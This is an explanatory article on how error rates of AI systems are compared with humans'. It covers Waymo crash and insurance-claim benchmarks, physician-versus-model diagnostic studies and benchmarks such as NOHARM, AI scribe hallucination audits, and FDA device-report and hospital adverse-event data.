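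The claims evidence is also getting old. The second study covers only about 9% of the driverless miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price robotaxi insurance, still uses the study as a benchmark. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' trade association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers rate automated miles differently from human ones. The two claims studies mostly address frequency, and a fleet with fewer claims could still cost more to insure if each claim were expensive enough.

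### Do people claim against a company as often as against a driver?

A car that other drivers often hit can have many crashes but few liability claims. In California's early test data, other vehicles had struck the automated car from behind in 73% of its crashes in autonomous mode (Goodall, 2021, *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*). Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger for rear-ending others than for being rear-ended. One would therefore expect automated driving to reduce liability claims more than crashes.

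People may also be less willing, or less able, to claim against a robotaxi company. Combining the first claims study with the crash rates from Kusano and colleagues roughly shows how often crashes lead to claims. Waymo had 0.78 damage claims and 8.8 crashes per million miles, or about 9 claims per 100 crashes. Human drivers had 3.26 claims and an estimated 9.67 crashes, or about 34 per 100.

Much of that gap can be explained by the kinds of crashes Waymo had. Many happened while its car was parked or properly stopped, and about half were so light that neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph. Excluding the lightest crashes gives 17 claims per 100 crashes. The remaining difference could reflect who was to blame or reluctance to claim, and these figures can't separate the two.

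Uber's records offer a crude test of whether people are reluctant to claim when a large company is involved. Chen and Shladover analysed the company's 2020 reports to California's ride-hailing regulator, which list 2,158 crashes over 139 million miles in San Francisco. The reports list the Uber driver as mainly at fault in 23% of these crashes and the claimant in 55%, with the rest undetermined. The Uber driver may therefore have been mainly at fault in between 3.6 and 7.0 crashes per million miles, compared with Swiss Re's 3.26 damage claims per million miles for private drivers. Uber's figures count allegations rather than payments, and they come from denser streets on average. Still, they show no sign of reluctance, and many people claimed after crashes that were listed as mainly their own fault.

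A robotaxi might attract more claims than a private car because its passengers can't settle minor damage with the other driver in cash, and the car carries its owner's name. But Waymo's video could defeat doubtful claims that would succeed against a private driver, and an empty car has no passengers to claim for injuries. These effects could explain the whole 88% reduction only if people obtained payment from Waymo about an eighth as often as from a human driver after similar crashes. That is implausible, but a twofold difference would be hard to rule out.

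### Cameras in ordinary cars

A naturalistic driving study records people's everyday driving with cameras and motion sensors in their cars. Software flags sudden braking or swerving, and researchers watch the video to see whether the car hit anything. This method can catch a scrape against a pole that the driver never reports to the police or an insurer.

Google, whose car project later became Waymo, commissioned an early comparison of this kind. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, in *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, used recordings of more than 34 million miles of human driving from a federal research programme called SHRP 2. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with test drivers aboard. The recorders were different, but the researchers sorted both sets of crashes by the same severity scale:

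- Level 1 included crashes with an airbag deployment, an injury or a tow, or a change in speed of more than 20 mph.
- Level 2 covered crashes with at least $1,500 of damage, which one would expect the driver to report.
- Level 3 covered contact with minimal damage, along with kerb strikes and drifts off the road that could have ended worse.
- Level 4 was a tyre clipping the kerb at little risk, and the researchers left these out.

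The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI, 2016) reported that the usual comparison gave 8.7 crashes per million miles for Google's cars and 1.9 for the country as a whole, a rate ratio of 4.6. Counting only Level 1 and 2 crashes lowered Google's rate to 3.2, and correcting for unreported crashes raised the national rate to 4.2, which reduced the ratio to 0.76.

The ranking reversed only when both corrections were made. Removing Google's minor crashes alone would have left a ratio of 1.7, and correcting only the human rate would have left 2.1. But Google's rate of 3.2 crashes per million miles is based on about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, and VTTI warned that the difference was too uncertain for a confident conclusion. The result is also ten years old and applies to software with a human backup.

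### From police reports to recorders

Kusano and colleagues later compared Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with the SHRP 2 recordings and with a second recorder study in San Francisco. The table shows how the comparison changes with the human record used, while still counting all of Waymo's reported crashes with damage or injury. The recorder rows include crashes involving parked Waymos.

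| Source of the human rate | US human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate ratio | San Francisco human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 4.1 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Police reports, corrected for missing crashes | 8.9 | 0.99 | 10.5 | 1.57 |
| In-car recorders | 20.2 | 0.51 | 64.9 | 0.30 |

From the first row to the last, the human rate rises about fivefold nationally and elevenfold in San Francisco. The first row is unfair to Waymo for the same reasons that the fourfold claim fails, while the last row favours Waymo too much because it includes harmless kerb strikes. The SHRP 2 cars also drove on all kinds of road, including motorways.

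### How the San Francisco benchmark reached 64.9

The San Francisco rate comes from ride-hailing drivers whom researchers recorded between 2016 and 2018 for General Motors and Cruise. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national mileage data lack the detail needed to isolate dense city streets, so the University of Michigan institute set out to measure human driving where Cruise planned to operate.

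It used two overlapping fleets. According to Chen and Shladover, the Michigan fleet had 1,149 cars and recorded about 196 crashes in 5.4 million miles, or 36.2 per million miles. A smaller Virginia Tech fleet, with 89 cars and more precise instruments, recorded 21 crashes in 416,000 miles, or 50.5 per million miles. The final estimate of 64.9 is higher than both rates.

That can happen when each system misses crashes that the other records. Suppose two systems monitor the same cars and each records 10 crashes, 5 of which appear in both sets. Each system has recorded half of the other's crashes, so the true total is probably about 20. The study had some cars in both fleets, and a statistical model used the overlap in a similar way to estimate the missing crashes. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* notes that Cruise developed this model itself.

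The estimate is sensitive to mistakes in matching. If 8 of the 10 crashes in the example were the same events but researchers recognised only 5, the estimate should be about 12 or 13 instead of 20. Chen and Shladover suspected this kind of double counting. They also objected that the study had found a lower "high confidence" rate in a small part of the city, then used a higher rate for the whole city. Either problem would make human drivers look worse, which would benefit Cruise.

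The rate for more serious crashes is more reliable, because Cruise found no discrepancy between the two systems at Level 2 or above, where the threshold was an impact of about 5 mph. The two fleets recorded 66 such crashes, or 11.8 per million miles. San Francisco's police-reported rate is half that, at 5.9, which suggests that many crashes even at 5 mph or more are missing from police data, although ride-hailing drivers may also crash more than others.

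Waymo had 8.0 crashes per million miles in San Francisco after Kusano and colleagues removed those that changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph. Dividing this by the human rate of 11.8 gives a ratio of 0.68. Waymo's figure still includes many impacts too light to appear in the human count, so a properly matched ratio would probably be lower. However, Waymo's rate is based on only 14 crashes, and the interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.1.

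Cruise used the benchmark to announce that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles, and 94% fewer in which they were the "primary contributor". The second figure assumes that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their collisions. Chen and Shladover calculated a much higher crash rate for Cruise, of 61 per million miles, from 44 driverless crashes in about 727,000 miles. That is almost the same as the benchmark of 64.9, and four times the 15.5 that Uber reported for its drivers in the same city. Cruise had announced a million driverless miles by then, so Chen and Shladover may have divided crashes from all its driverless trips by the miles from only some of them.

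Uber's figure is probably too low, because its drivers may not report every crash. The Michigan recorders found 2.3 times as many crashes per mile, and the Virginia Tech recorders found 3.3 times as many. If unreported crashes explained the whole difference, Uber's records would be missing between 57% and 69% of crashes, which is close to the federal estimate that police data miss 60% of damage-only crashes. This agreement may be partly luck, since the recorders counted kerb strikes and Uber's data came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic.

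### Newer recordings

More cars now carry cameras, but crash videos alone can't give a crash rate. *SAVeD* (2025) collected first-person videos from social media that show crashes and near misses in cars with driver assistance. The videos can show what happened in the seconds before an impact, which brief written reports often leave out. But nobody knows how many miles the same cars drove without incident, and people are more likely to post a dramatic near miss than a minor scrape.

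Tesla's comparison of its own cars with and without FSD comes closest to using identical recorders, but owners choose when to switch the software on. A dashcam or telematics company could build a better baseline for robotaxis by publishing the miles its customers drove on the streets where robotaxis operate and every impact above a stated change in speed. Researchers could then apply the same threshold to Waymo's crashes.

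### Where the records agree

The comparisons below use reasonably similar outcomes on both sides, apart from the kerb strikes in the recorder data.

| Kind of record | Outcome | Waymo's driverless miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police data and company filings, Kusano and colleagues | Police-reported crash | 7.1 million | 0.45 |
| Police data and company filings, Teoh and colleagues | Police-reportable crash | 50 million | 0.32 |
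| Liability claims, first study | Property damage | 3.8 million | 0.24 |
| Liability claims, second study | Property damage | 25.3 million | 0.12 |
| Liability claims, second study | Bodily injury | 25.3 million | 0.08 |
| SHRP 2 recorders, national | Any recorded crash | 7.1 million | 0.51 |
| Ride-hail recorders, San Francisco | Any recorded crash | 1.8 million | 0.30 |

All seven comparisons favour Waymo, and their agreement adds some support because the human records have different weaknesses. Police miss minor crashes, insurers miss damage that nobody claims for, and recorders capture too many events. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage for all seven and four of them use its crash filings.

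When Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's police-reported crashes with the national human average, instead of the local one in the table, the ratio was 0.51, the same as with the SHRP 2 recorders. If Waymo's lower rate had only meant that fewer of its crashes were reported to police, the recorder comparison should have been less favorable to Waymo.

The claims ratios are lower than the rest, which fits a fleet that seldom causes crashes but still gets hit. The opposite pattern, in which a company's crash filings fell while liability claims against it held steady, would be worrying because the company might be failing to report crashes or might be at fault in a larger share of the remaining ones. An insurer could check for unreported crashes by matching each paid claim to a federal filing. Since June 2025, some claims for less than $1,000 of damage may legitimately have no filing, but a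 missing filing for an injury or a larger repair would suggest that the company had failed to report a crash.

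## Who decides what counts as an error when AI is tested against doctors?

Other doctors usually decide. They write the right answers or the marking scheme, and often mark the responses too. Because the AI system and the doctors work on the same cases, unreported events are less of a problem than with crashes. But the result depends on the reference standard, the judgment, test or later fact that the researchers treat as the right answer, and their choice can favour either the AI system or the doctors.

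### Panels, later diagnoses, biopsies and rubrics

Suppose a panel of specialists sets the reference answers for 100 scans and gets 10 of them wrong. An AI system that reads all 100 correctly will disagree with the panel 10 times, so its measured error rate will be 10%. A doctor who trained the same way as the panel and makes the same 10 mistakes will have a measured error rate of zero. Comparison with the panel's answers can show that an AI system agrees with specialists more often than other doctors do, but not that it is better than the specialists. The bias can also favour the AI system if its developers trained it on the opinions of similar specialists and it learned their mistakes.

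A later diagnosis is made with hindsight, but it still depends on which tests the doctors ordered. If nobody tested for a blood clot, the patient's record won't show one, and an AI system that suggested a clot will be marked wrong even if it was right.

A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, is more independent, but patients have one only when somebody suspects a problem. If doctors chose whom to biopsy based on their own reading of the scans, a cancer that only the AI system spotted would have no biopsy to confirm it. Leaving such patients out would hide the doctors' misses, and treating them as healthy would make the AI system's correct findings count as false alarms. If the AI system had chosen who got a biopsy, the doctors would have the same disadvantage.

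Many questions about treatment have no single right answer, so researchers use a rubric, a list of things that a good response should include, with points for each. A rubric favours long answers if markers don't deduct points for needless suggestions, but it can favour short ones if they deduct points for every suggestion that isn't on the list.

### OpenAI's o1 against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Five tested an early version, o1-preview, on written cases and used physicians' results from earlier studies. The table covers four of these five.

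| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult published cases | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | 78% | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| 20 teaching cases | Perfect score for explaining the reasoning | 78 of 80 responses | 28 of 80 for senior physicians, 16 of 72 for trainees |
| 5 cases about managing a patient | Median rubric score | 89% | 34%, or 41% with help from GPT-4 |
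| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median rubric score | 97% | 74%, or 76% with help from GPT-4 |

The difference on the six unpublished cases could be due to chance, since the confidence interval just includes zero.

In the fifth experiment, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. An expert panel based the reference answers on published research. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the same work, gives the individual estimates. In a case of possible heart disease, the reference probability after a positive stress test was 2% to 11%. The model's median estimate was 10.9%, and the clinicians' was 70%. If the researchers had used the typical clinician's answer as the standard, they would have marked the model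 wrong.

Doctors and AI can also make the same mistake. In a case about urinary tract infection, the reference probability of infection after a positive test was at most 8.3%, but the clinicians' median estimate was 80% and the model's was 90%. A standard based on clinical opinion could have counted both estimates as correct.

The sixth experiment used real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers chose them at random from those later admitted to a general ward or intensive care, and the final analysis covered 76. According to the preprint, two of its authors, both internal medicine specialists, read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. Two other internal medicine physicians and the full o1 model then saw only what the record had contained at three earlier points, and listed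 up to five possible diagnoses each time.

A computer program put all the lists into the same style to hide who had written them. The two authors who had set the final diagnoses then graded the lists. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
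| After an emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Out of 76 patients, o1's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and two at admission. The blinding seems to have worked, because the graders nearly always said they couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written a list. But they initially gave the same score only 54% of the time, so even two doctors who had agreed on the diagnosis often disagreed about how close a list came to it.

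Brodeur told DHInsights that the model and the physicians converge as more information becomes available. One reason may be that the later records included other doctors' conclusions. By the time of admission, the model and both physicians could read the hospital team's assessment and plan.

### More points for longer lists

The scores of 89% and 34% on the management cases attracted a lot of attention. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which also appeared as an online letter at *Science*, allenlimd objects to the rubric behind them. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does checking whether the patient has enough to eat, and there is no penalty for ordering a needless test.

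The published cases had a similar problem. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below full marks.

Penalizing needless tests could reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a rubric has 20 useful items, worth one point each. A doctor suggests 8 of them and nothing else, and scores 40%. A model suggests 18 of them along with 12 needless tests, and scores 90%. If the rubric deducts a point for each needless test, the model's score falls to 30%, below the doctor's.

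But long answers probably don't explain the whole gap. GPT-4, which also tends to write at length, scored only 42% on the same management cases. In the emergency experiment, everyone was limited to five diagnoses, and o1 still did better at triage. So the objection is much stronger against the 89% than against the emergency results.

The practising physicians' score of 34% is also hard to interpret. They may have managed the patients badly, or they may not have written down everything that the 25 experts who agreed on the rubric could think of. Different graders scored the model's answers and the physicians' answers, which came from an earlier trial.

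That trial assessed potential harm as well as rubric scores. *Better Together* (2025), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, reports that 3.7% of answers from doctors using GPT-4 could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% from doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on the rubric, but the potential for severe harm was almost the same in both groups.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that cases that clinicians have tidied up for teaching may overstate how well AI would do with messy records. They also replaced "superhuman" in the preprint's title with a more neutral description in the published paper.

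### The diagnosis that could kill

An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether a patient has something that could be fatal. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the diagnosis score ignores this aim. If a patient has chest pain, an emergency doctor who can list only five diagnoses may leave out heartburn in favor of rarer, more dangerous conditions. If the patient does have heartburn, the list scores badly even though the doctor did what the situation required. A model that guessed common conditions better but missed more heart attacks could get the higher score.

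Panthagani also points out that the study didn't test any emergency doctors. This weakens the headlines about AI beating them, and NPR issued a correction. The physicians o1 beat specialised in internal medicine, so emergency doctors' habit of listing deadly conditions first is unlikely to explain why it did better. Her objection mainly limits what we can conclude about emergency care from o1's lead.

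Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often centre on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar distinction in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He called the paper excellent but said the task was to give a second opinion, which is different from making decisions in real time.

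The researchers did count deadly conditions in the written teaching cases. For 18 of these cases, an earlier study had listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage. In the median case, o1-preview included 92% of them, which was not significantly more than senior physicians, trainees or GPT-4 included. The model clearly led on other measures but not on this one, which is the closest to Panthagani's concern, though 18 cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

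### Counting what the answer leaves out

NOHARM, a benchmark for medical advice, deals with both objections more directly by grading each possible action for the harm it could cause. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Eight language models suggested actions a doctor might take, and the researchers merged these into 4,249 options. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, independently rated each option on a scale from 1 to 9.

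- **7 to 9:** the doctor should do this, and leaving it out could cause mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm.
- **4 to 6:** the benefit is uncertain.
- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not do this, and doing it could cause severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) harm.

The researchers counted harm as severe only if all three raters agreed. Otherwise they lowered it to moderate.

One case involved a woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted badly to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently, and its answer was graded as having no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker answer, advising her to have the next infusion with precautions. Recommending something harmful is an error of commission, and failing to recommend something important is an error of omission.

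*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on using AI models to judge medical answers, summarises the results for 20 general language models and 4 clinical tools that look up medical sources. The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The best system's figure was 2.9%. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who always recommended doing nothing. That advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

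The benchmark counts omissions as well as harmful recommendations, so an adviser who does nothing ranks below every model tested. If it counted only harmful recommendations, that adviser would get a perfect score and rank first.

Counting omissions can also change how the models rank. In an earlier version of the benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at avoiding recommendations of uncertain value but the worst at including everything important, which it did in 28% of cases. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one of its scenarios about making risky behaviour safer, GPT-5.2 scored 4 and the other five models scored 1 or 2.

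The ranking also depends on whether researchers count errors or cases. In the earlier NOHARM version, doing nothing led to 29 severe errors across the 100 cases, fewer than the roughly 40 for each of the two worst models. But those 29 errors fell in about 29 different cases, more than for any model, since none had severe errors in more than about 22.

The large share of omissions is partly due to how the benchmark works. In the earlier version, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors, but they also made up 64% of the severe errors of a program that chose its recommendations at random. The models' share was therefore only 13 percentage points higher than chance would predict.

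### How the doctors did on NOHARM

For the earlier version, ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases without AI. On an overall safety score, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The physicians did worse than the average model mainly because they left out something important more often. The share of cases with nothing important missing was 15.6 percentage points higher for the average model, but it was no better than the physicians at avoiding recommendations of uncertain value.

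When treating a patient, the doctors might not have omitted the things they left out of their written answers. An AI program compares each answer with the specialists' ratings, and Wu and colleagues found that it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors may not think of as part of a written reply, even when the instructions ask for them. Counting omissions can therefore favour longer answers, as the rubric in the o1 study did. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty for length, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but that doesn't show whether brevity lowered the doctors' scores.

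The revised version added a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each answered six cases, two using conventional resources, two using GPT-5.4 and two using anything they liked. AI assistance significantly improved their scores. Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they left many of its good suggestions out of their answers. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. The physicians and the model evidently made different mistakes, which ranking one against the other doesn't show.

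Specialists, mostly from academic hospitals, still decided what counted as good advice. If a model suggested something better than the specialists would have done, it would get no credit and might be marked down. Language models supplied the list of options, so doctors could be at a disadvantage if they thought of a sensible step that none of the models had suggested. Wu and colleagues caution that the benchmark's harm rates apply to these selected cases and are not rates of harm to real patients.

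### Hallucinations in notes by software and by doctors

Clinical notes are easier to check, because reviewers can compare them with a recording. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 consultations in five specialties. For each one, an AI scribe and a physician who had not been at the consultation each wrote a note. Two reviewers from the same specialty then compared the notes, which they knew only as "Model 1" and "Model 2". They marked hallucinations (invented content) in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

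The software's rate is about one and a half times the physicians', or 11 more notes in every 100. Without the physicians' rate, a reader might assume that a doctor's note would have contained no invented content and blame the software for all 31%. The physicians' rate also gives some idea of how often reviewers raise false alarms. If reviewers had wrongly flagged 10% of the notes on each side, the true rates would be about 21% and 10%, and the software's notes would be roughly twice as likely to contain invented content.

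The reviewers marked only whether a note contained a hallucination, so a trivial one counted the same as a dangerous one. They preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, even though the AI notes contained hallucinations more often. They rated the AI notes as more thorough and the physicians' notes as more concise and slightly more accurate.

Some of the researchers worked for Suki, which makes the scribe, and the recordings came from Suki's database. Blinding the reviewers limited the company's influence on the scores, but its staff designed the test and selected the recordings. The AI notes date from October 2024, and Palm and colleagues call them somewhat outdated.

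The human baseline is also narrow because one physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so an unusually good or careless writer could change the result. The two reviewers preferred the physician's notes 88% and 65% of the time in obstetrics and gynaecology, but 30% and 10% in general medicine.

Having physicians work from the recording made the comparison fairer because it gave them the same information as the software. A doctor in the room might have noted something that nobody said aloud, which a reviewer with only the recording could have mistaken for a hallucination. Clinicians in an Australian hospital trial reported having to add such details to the AI scribe's drafts (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*).

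In the same trial, a senior clinician from the project team compared 18 AI notes with the treating clinicians' notes. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 for overall quality, and the clinicians' notes scored 34.6. The AI notes also averaged 4.83 out of 5 on a separate scale for freedom from hallucination. The clinicians' notes weren't scored on that scale, so the result can't show whether the AI notes contained more invented information than the clinicians' notes.

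## Are clinical errors by AI and by clinicians found and recorded in the same way?

In everyday care, errors by AI and by clinicians are usually found and recorded in different ways. In the United States, problems with AI medical devices go into a federal database of device reports. A clinician's mistake may appear in a hospital's incident reports, a chart review, a complaint or a lawsuit, but many are never recorded. Neither kind of record gives a usable error rate, so comparing them reveals little about whether AI or clinicians are safer. Researchers can avoid this problem in a randomised trial by measuring the same outcome in the same way in both groups. However, the trials in Swedish breast screening and Kenyan primary care compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, and didn't test AI alone.

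### Where each kind of error goes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps reports about them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, as well as malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Reporting is voluntary for health professionals and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

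A report of an AI error depends on somebody suspecting the device. If a doctor misses a tumour after software has marked the scan as normal, the hospital may attribute the error to the doctor, and the manufacturer may never hear of it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives this failure to connect harm with a device as one reason for under-reporting. Other reasons are that staff don't know how to report and that many workplaces have a culture of not reporting.

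The same injury can also appear in both records. Suppose a navigation system shows a surgeon the wrong position for an instrument, and the surgeon cuts an artery. The hospital may log a surgical complication while the manufacturer reports a device problem. Anyone who took AI failures from MAUDE and surgeons' errors from hospital files would count the injury twice, once against the AI and once against the surgeon.

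### What a device report can show

By August 2024 the FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 823 of these devices and linked them to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023.

Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood-sugar monitor that people use at home. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their table, where the four largest product categories account for 82%. With either figure, the reports provide almost no information about most AI devices.

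The two products aren't necessarily worse than the rest. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device. A monitor with 275 reports could be very safe if people have used it millions of times. Another product, which relays alarms from heart monitors to hospital staff, had only two reports, but in both the alert never reached the right person.

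Many of the reports also don't describe an AI error. Two were classified as deaths, but in each case the family or the manufacturer indicated that the device wasn't responsible. One user of the blood-sugar monitor got a wrong reading from an expired test strip. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported this as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst who had worked on the result.

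The reports often lack the information researchers need to settle such questions. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether a health professional had reported it, compared with 43% of reports for medical devices in general.

Other AI errors are visible only across many patients, so they could never appear in a report about one. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with software that gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease. If that person turns out to be healthy, the software isn't necessarily wrong, since one in five such people should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 people and only 30 of them are ill, its estimates are far too high. Doctors also misjudge probabilities, as the tests on written cases showed, and those errors aren't recorded in incident reports either.

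Even when reports do concern the software, the error count depends on who reviews them. Sixteen MAUDE reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The company attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed but declined to explain every case. A researcher could therefore count sixteen errors or one, and the public record doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

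Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. In a separate analysis of 266 reports, Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* found that 11% of events involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithms, while 82% involved trouble acquiring the data the AI needed. Counting every report as an AI error would therefore greatly overstate the number of recorded AI errors and still miss those that nobody noticed or reported.

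Recalls also record device failures. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. The denominator is the number of devices, so this rate doesn't show how many patients received a wrong result. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on AI safety in health care, the literature still has no single estimate of AI-related harm with a proper denominator.

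### More reports after a surgical device gained AI

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events involving the TruDi Navigation System since its maker added machine learning to it in 2021. The device shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the about three years it was on sale before the change, the FDA received eight reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury.

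According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery and are suing, alleging that the AI contributed. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a causal link, and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

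Reporting rose roughly ninefold, from eight reports in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in about four years (about 25 a year). This doesn't show that operations became nine times as risky, because the number of reports per operation would have stayed the same if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021. Publicity or lawsuits may also have made people more willing to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The agency cautions that reports alone can't establish blame.

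Estimating the AI's effect would require the number of operations before and after the change, a record of which ones used the new feature, and an equally thorough search for injuries in both periods. To compare the system with surgeons working unaided, researchers would need the injury rate in similar operations without navigation. MAUDE can't supply that rate, because TruDi's maker has nothing to report when a surgeon punctures the skull base without using the device.

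The rise is still a good reason to investigate. Ten reported injuries could reveal a dangerous fault even if nobody knows how many operations went well, and the database exists to find such faults.

### How the search changes the human count

The number of errors or injuries that a hospital finds depends heavily on how it looks for them. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, applied three detection methods to the same 795 patient records from three large US hospitals.

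The most thorough method was a structured chart review called the Global Trigger Tool. Trained reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, look through each chart for clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal test result, an order to stop a drug, or a dose of an antidote. If they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor checks their conclusion. The second method was an automated search of the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign when patients leave. The third was the hospitals' own voluntary reports.

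American Medical News (2011) published the results by severity.

| Harm to the patient | Chart review | Discharge codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needing treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, with a longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needing life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Chart review with a trigger tool found almost 90 times as many harms as voluntary reporting did. The voluntary reports didn't include even the deaths or the cases that needed life-saving treatment. At one hospital, a team also studied everything known about each patient to check these two methods and a third, discharge codes. The trigger tool had identified 95% of the patients who had suffered harm, discharge codes had identified 6%, and voluntary reports had identified none.

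These hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so neglect probably doesn't explain the low number of reports. However, the records date from 2004, and reporting may have improved since then. In the more recent federal review of Medicare patients, hospitals had captured about half of the harm events that inspectors found. The two reviews give very different estimates of the share of harm that a hospital's own reports contain, though they covered different patients and defined a captured event differently.

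Classen and colleagues' figures work out to 0.5 harms per 100 hospital admissions from voluntary reports and 45 from chart review. A hypothetical AI system for managing hospital patients that caused 5 harms per 100 admissions, all of them recorded, would look ten times as dangerous as ordinary care by the first figure and one-ninth as dangerous by the second.

Even the higher figure is a rate of harm, not of clinicians' errors. Classen and colleagues counted physical injuries that medical care had caused or contributed to, and deliberately didn't ask whether they were preventable. A fair comparison would also have to count the AI system's unavoidable harms.

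### Auditing the software's notes but not the doctors'

A hospital that introduces AI may check the software's work much more closely than it has ever checked its doctors' work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used it to draft 7,545 notes. They audited 356 of these drafts, all from their own consultations, usually on the same day.

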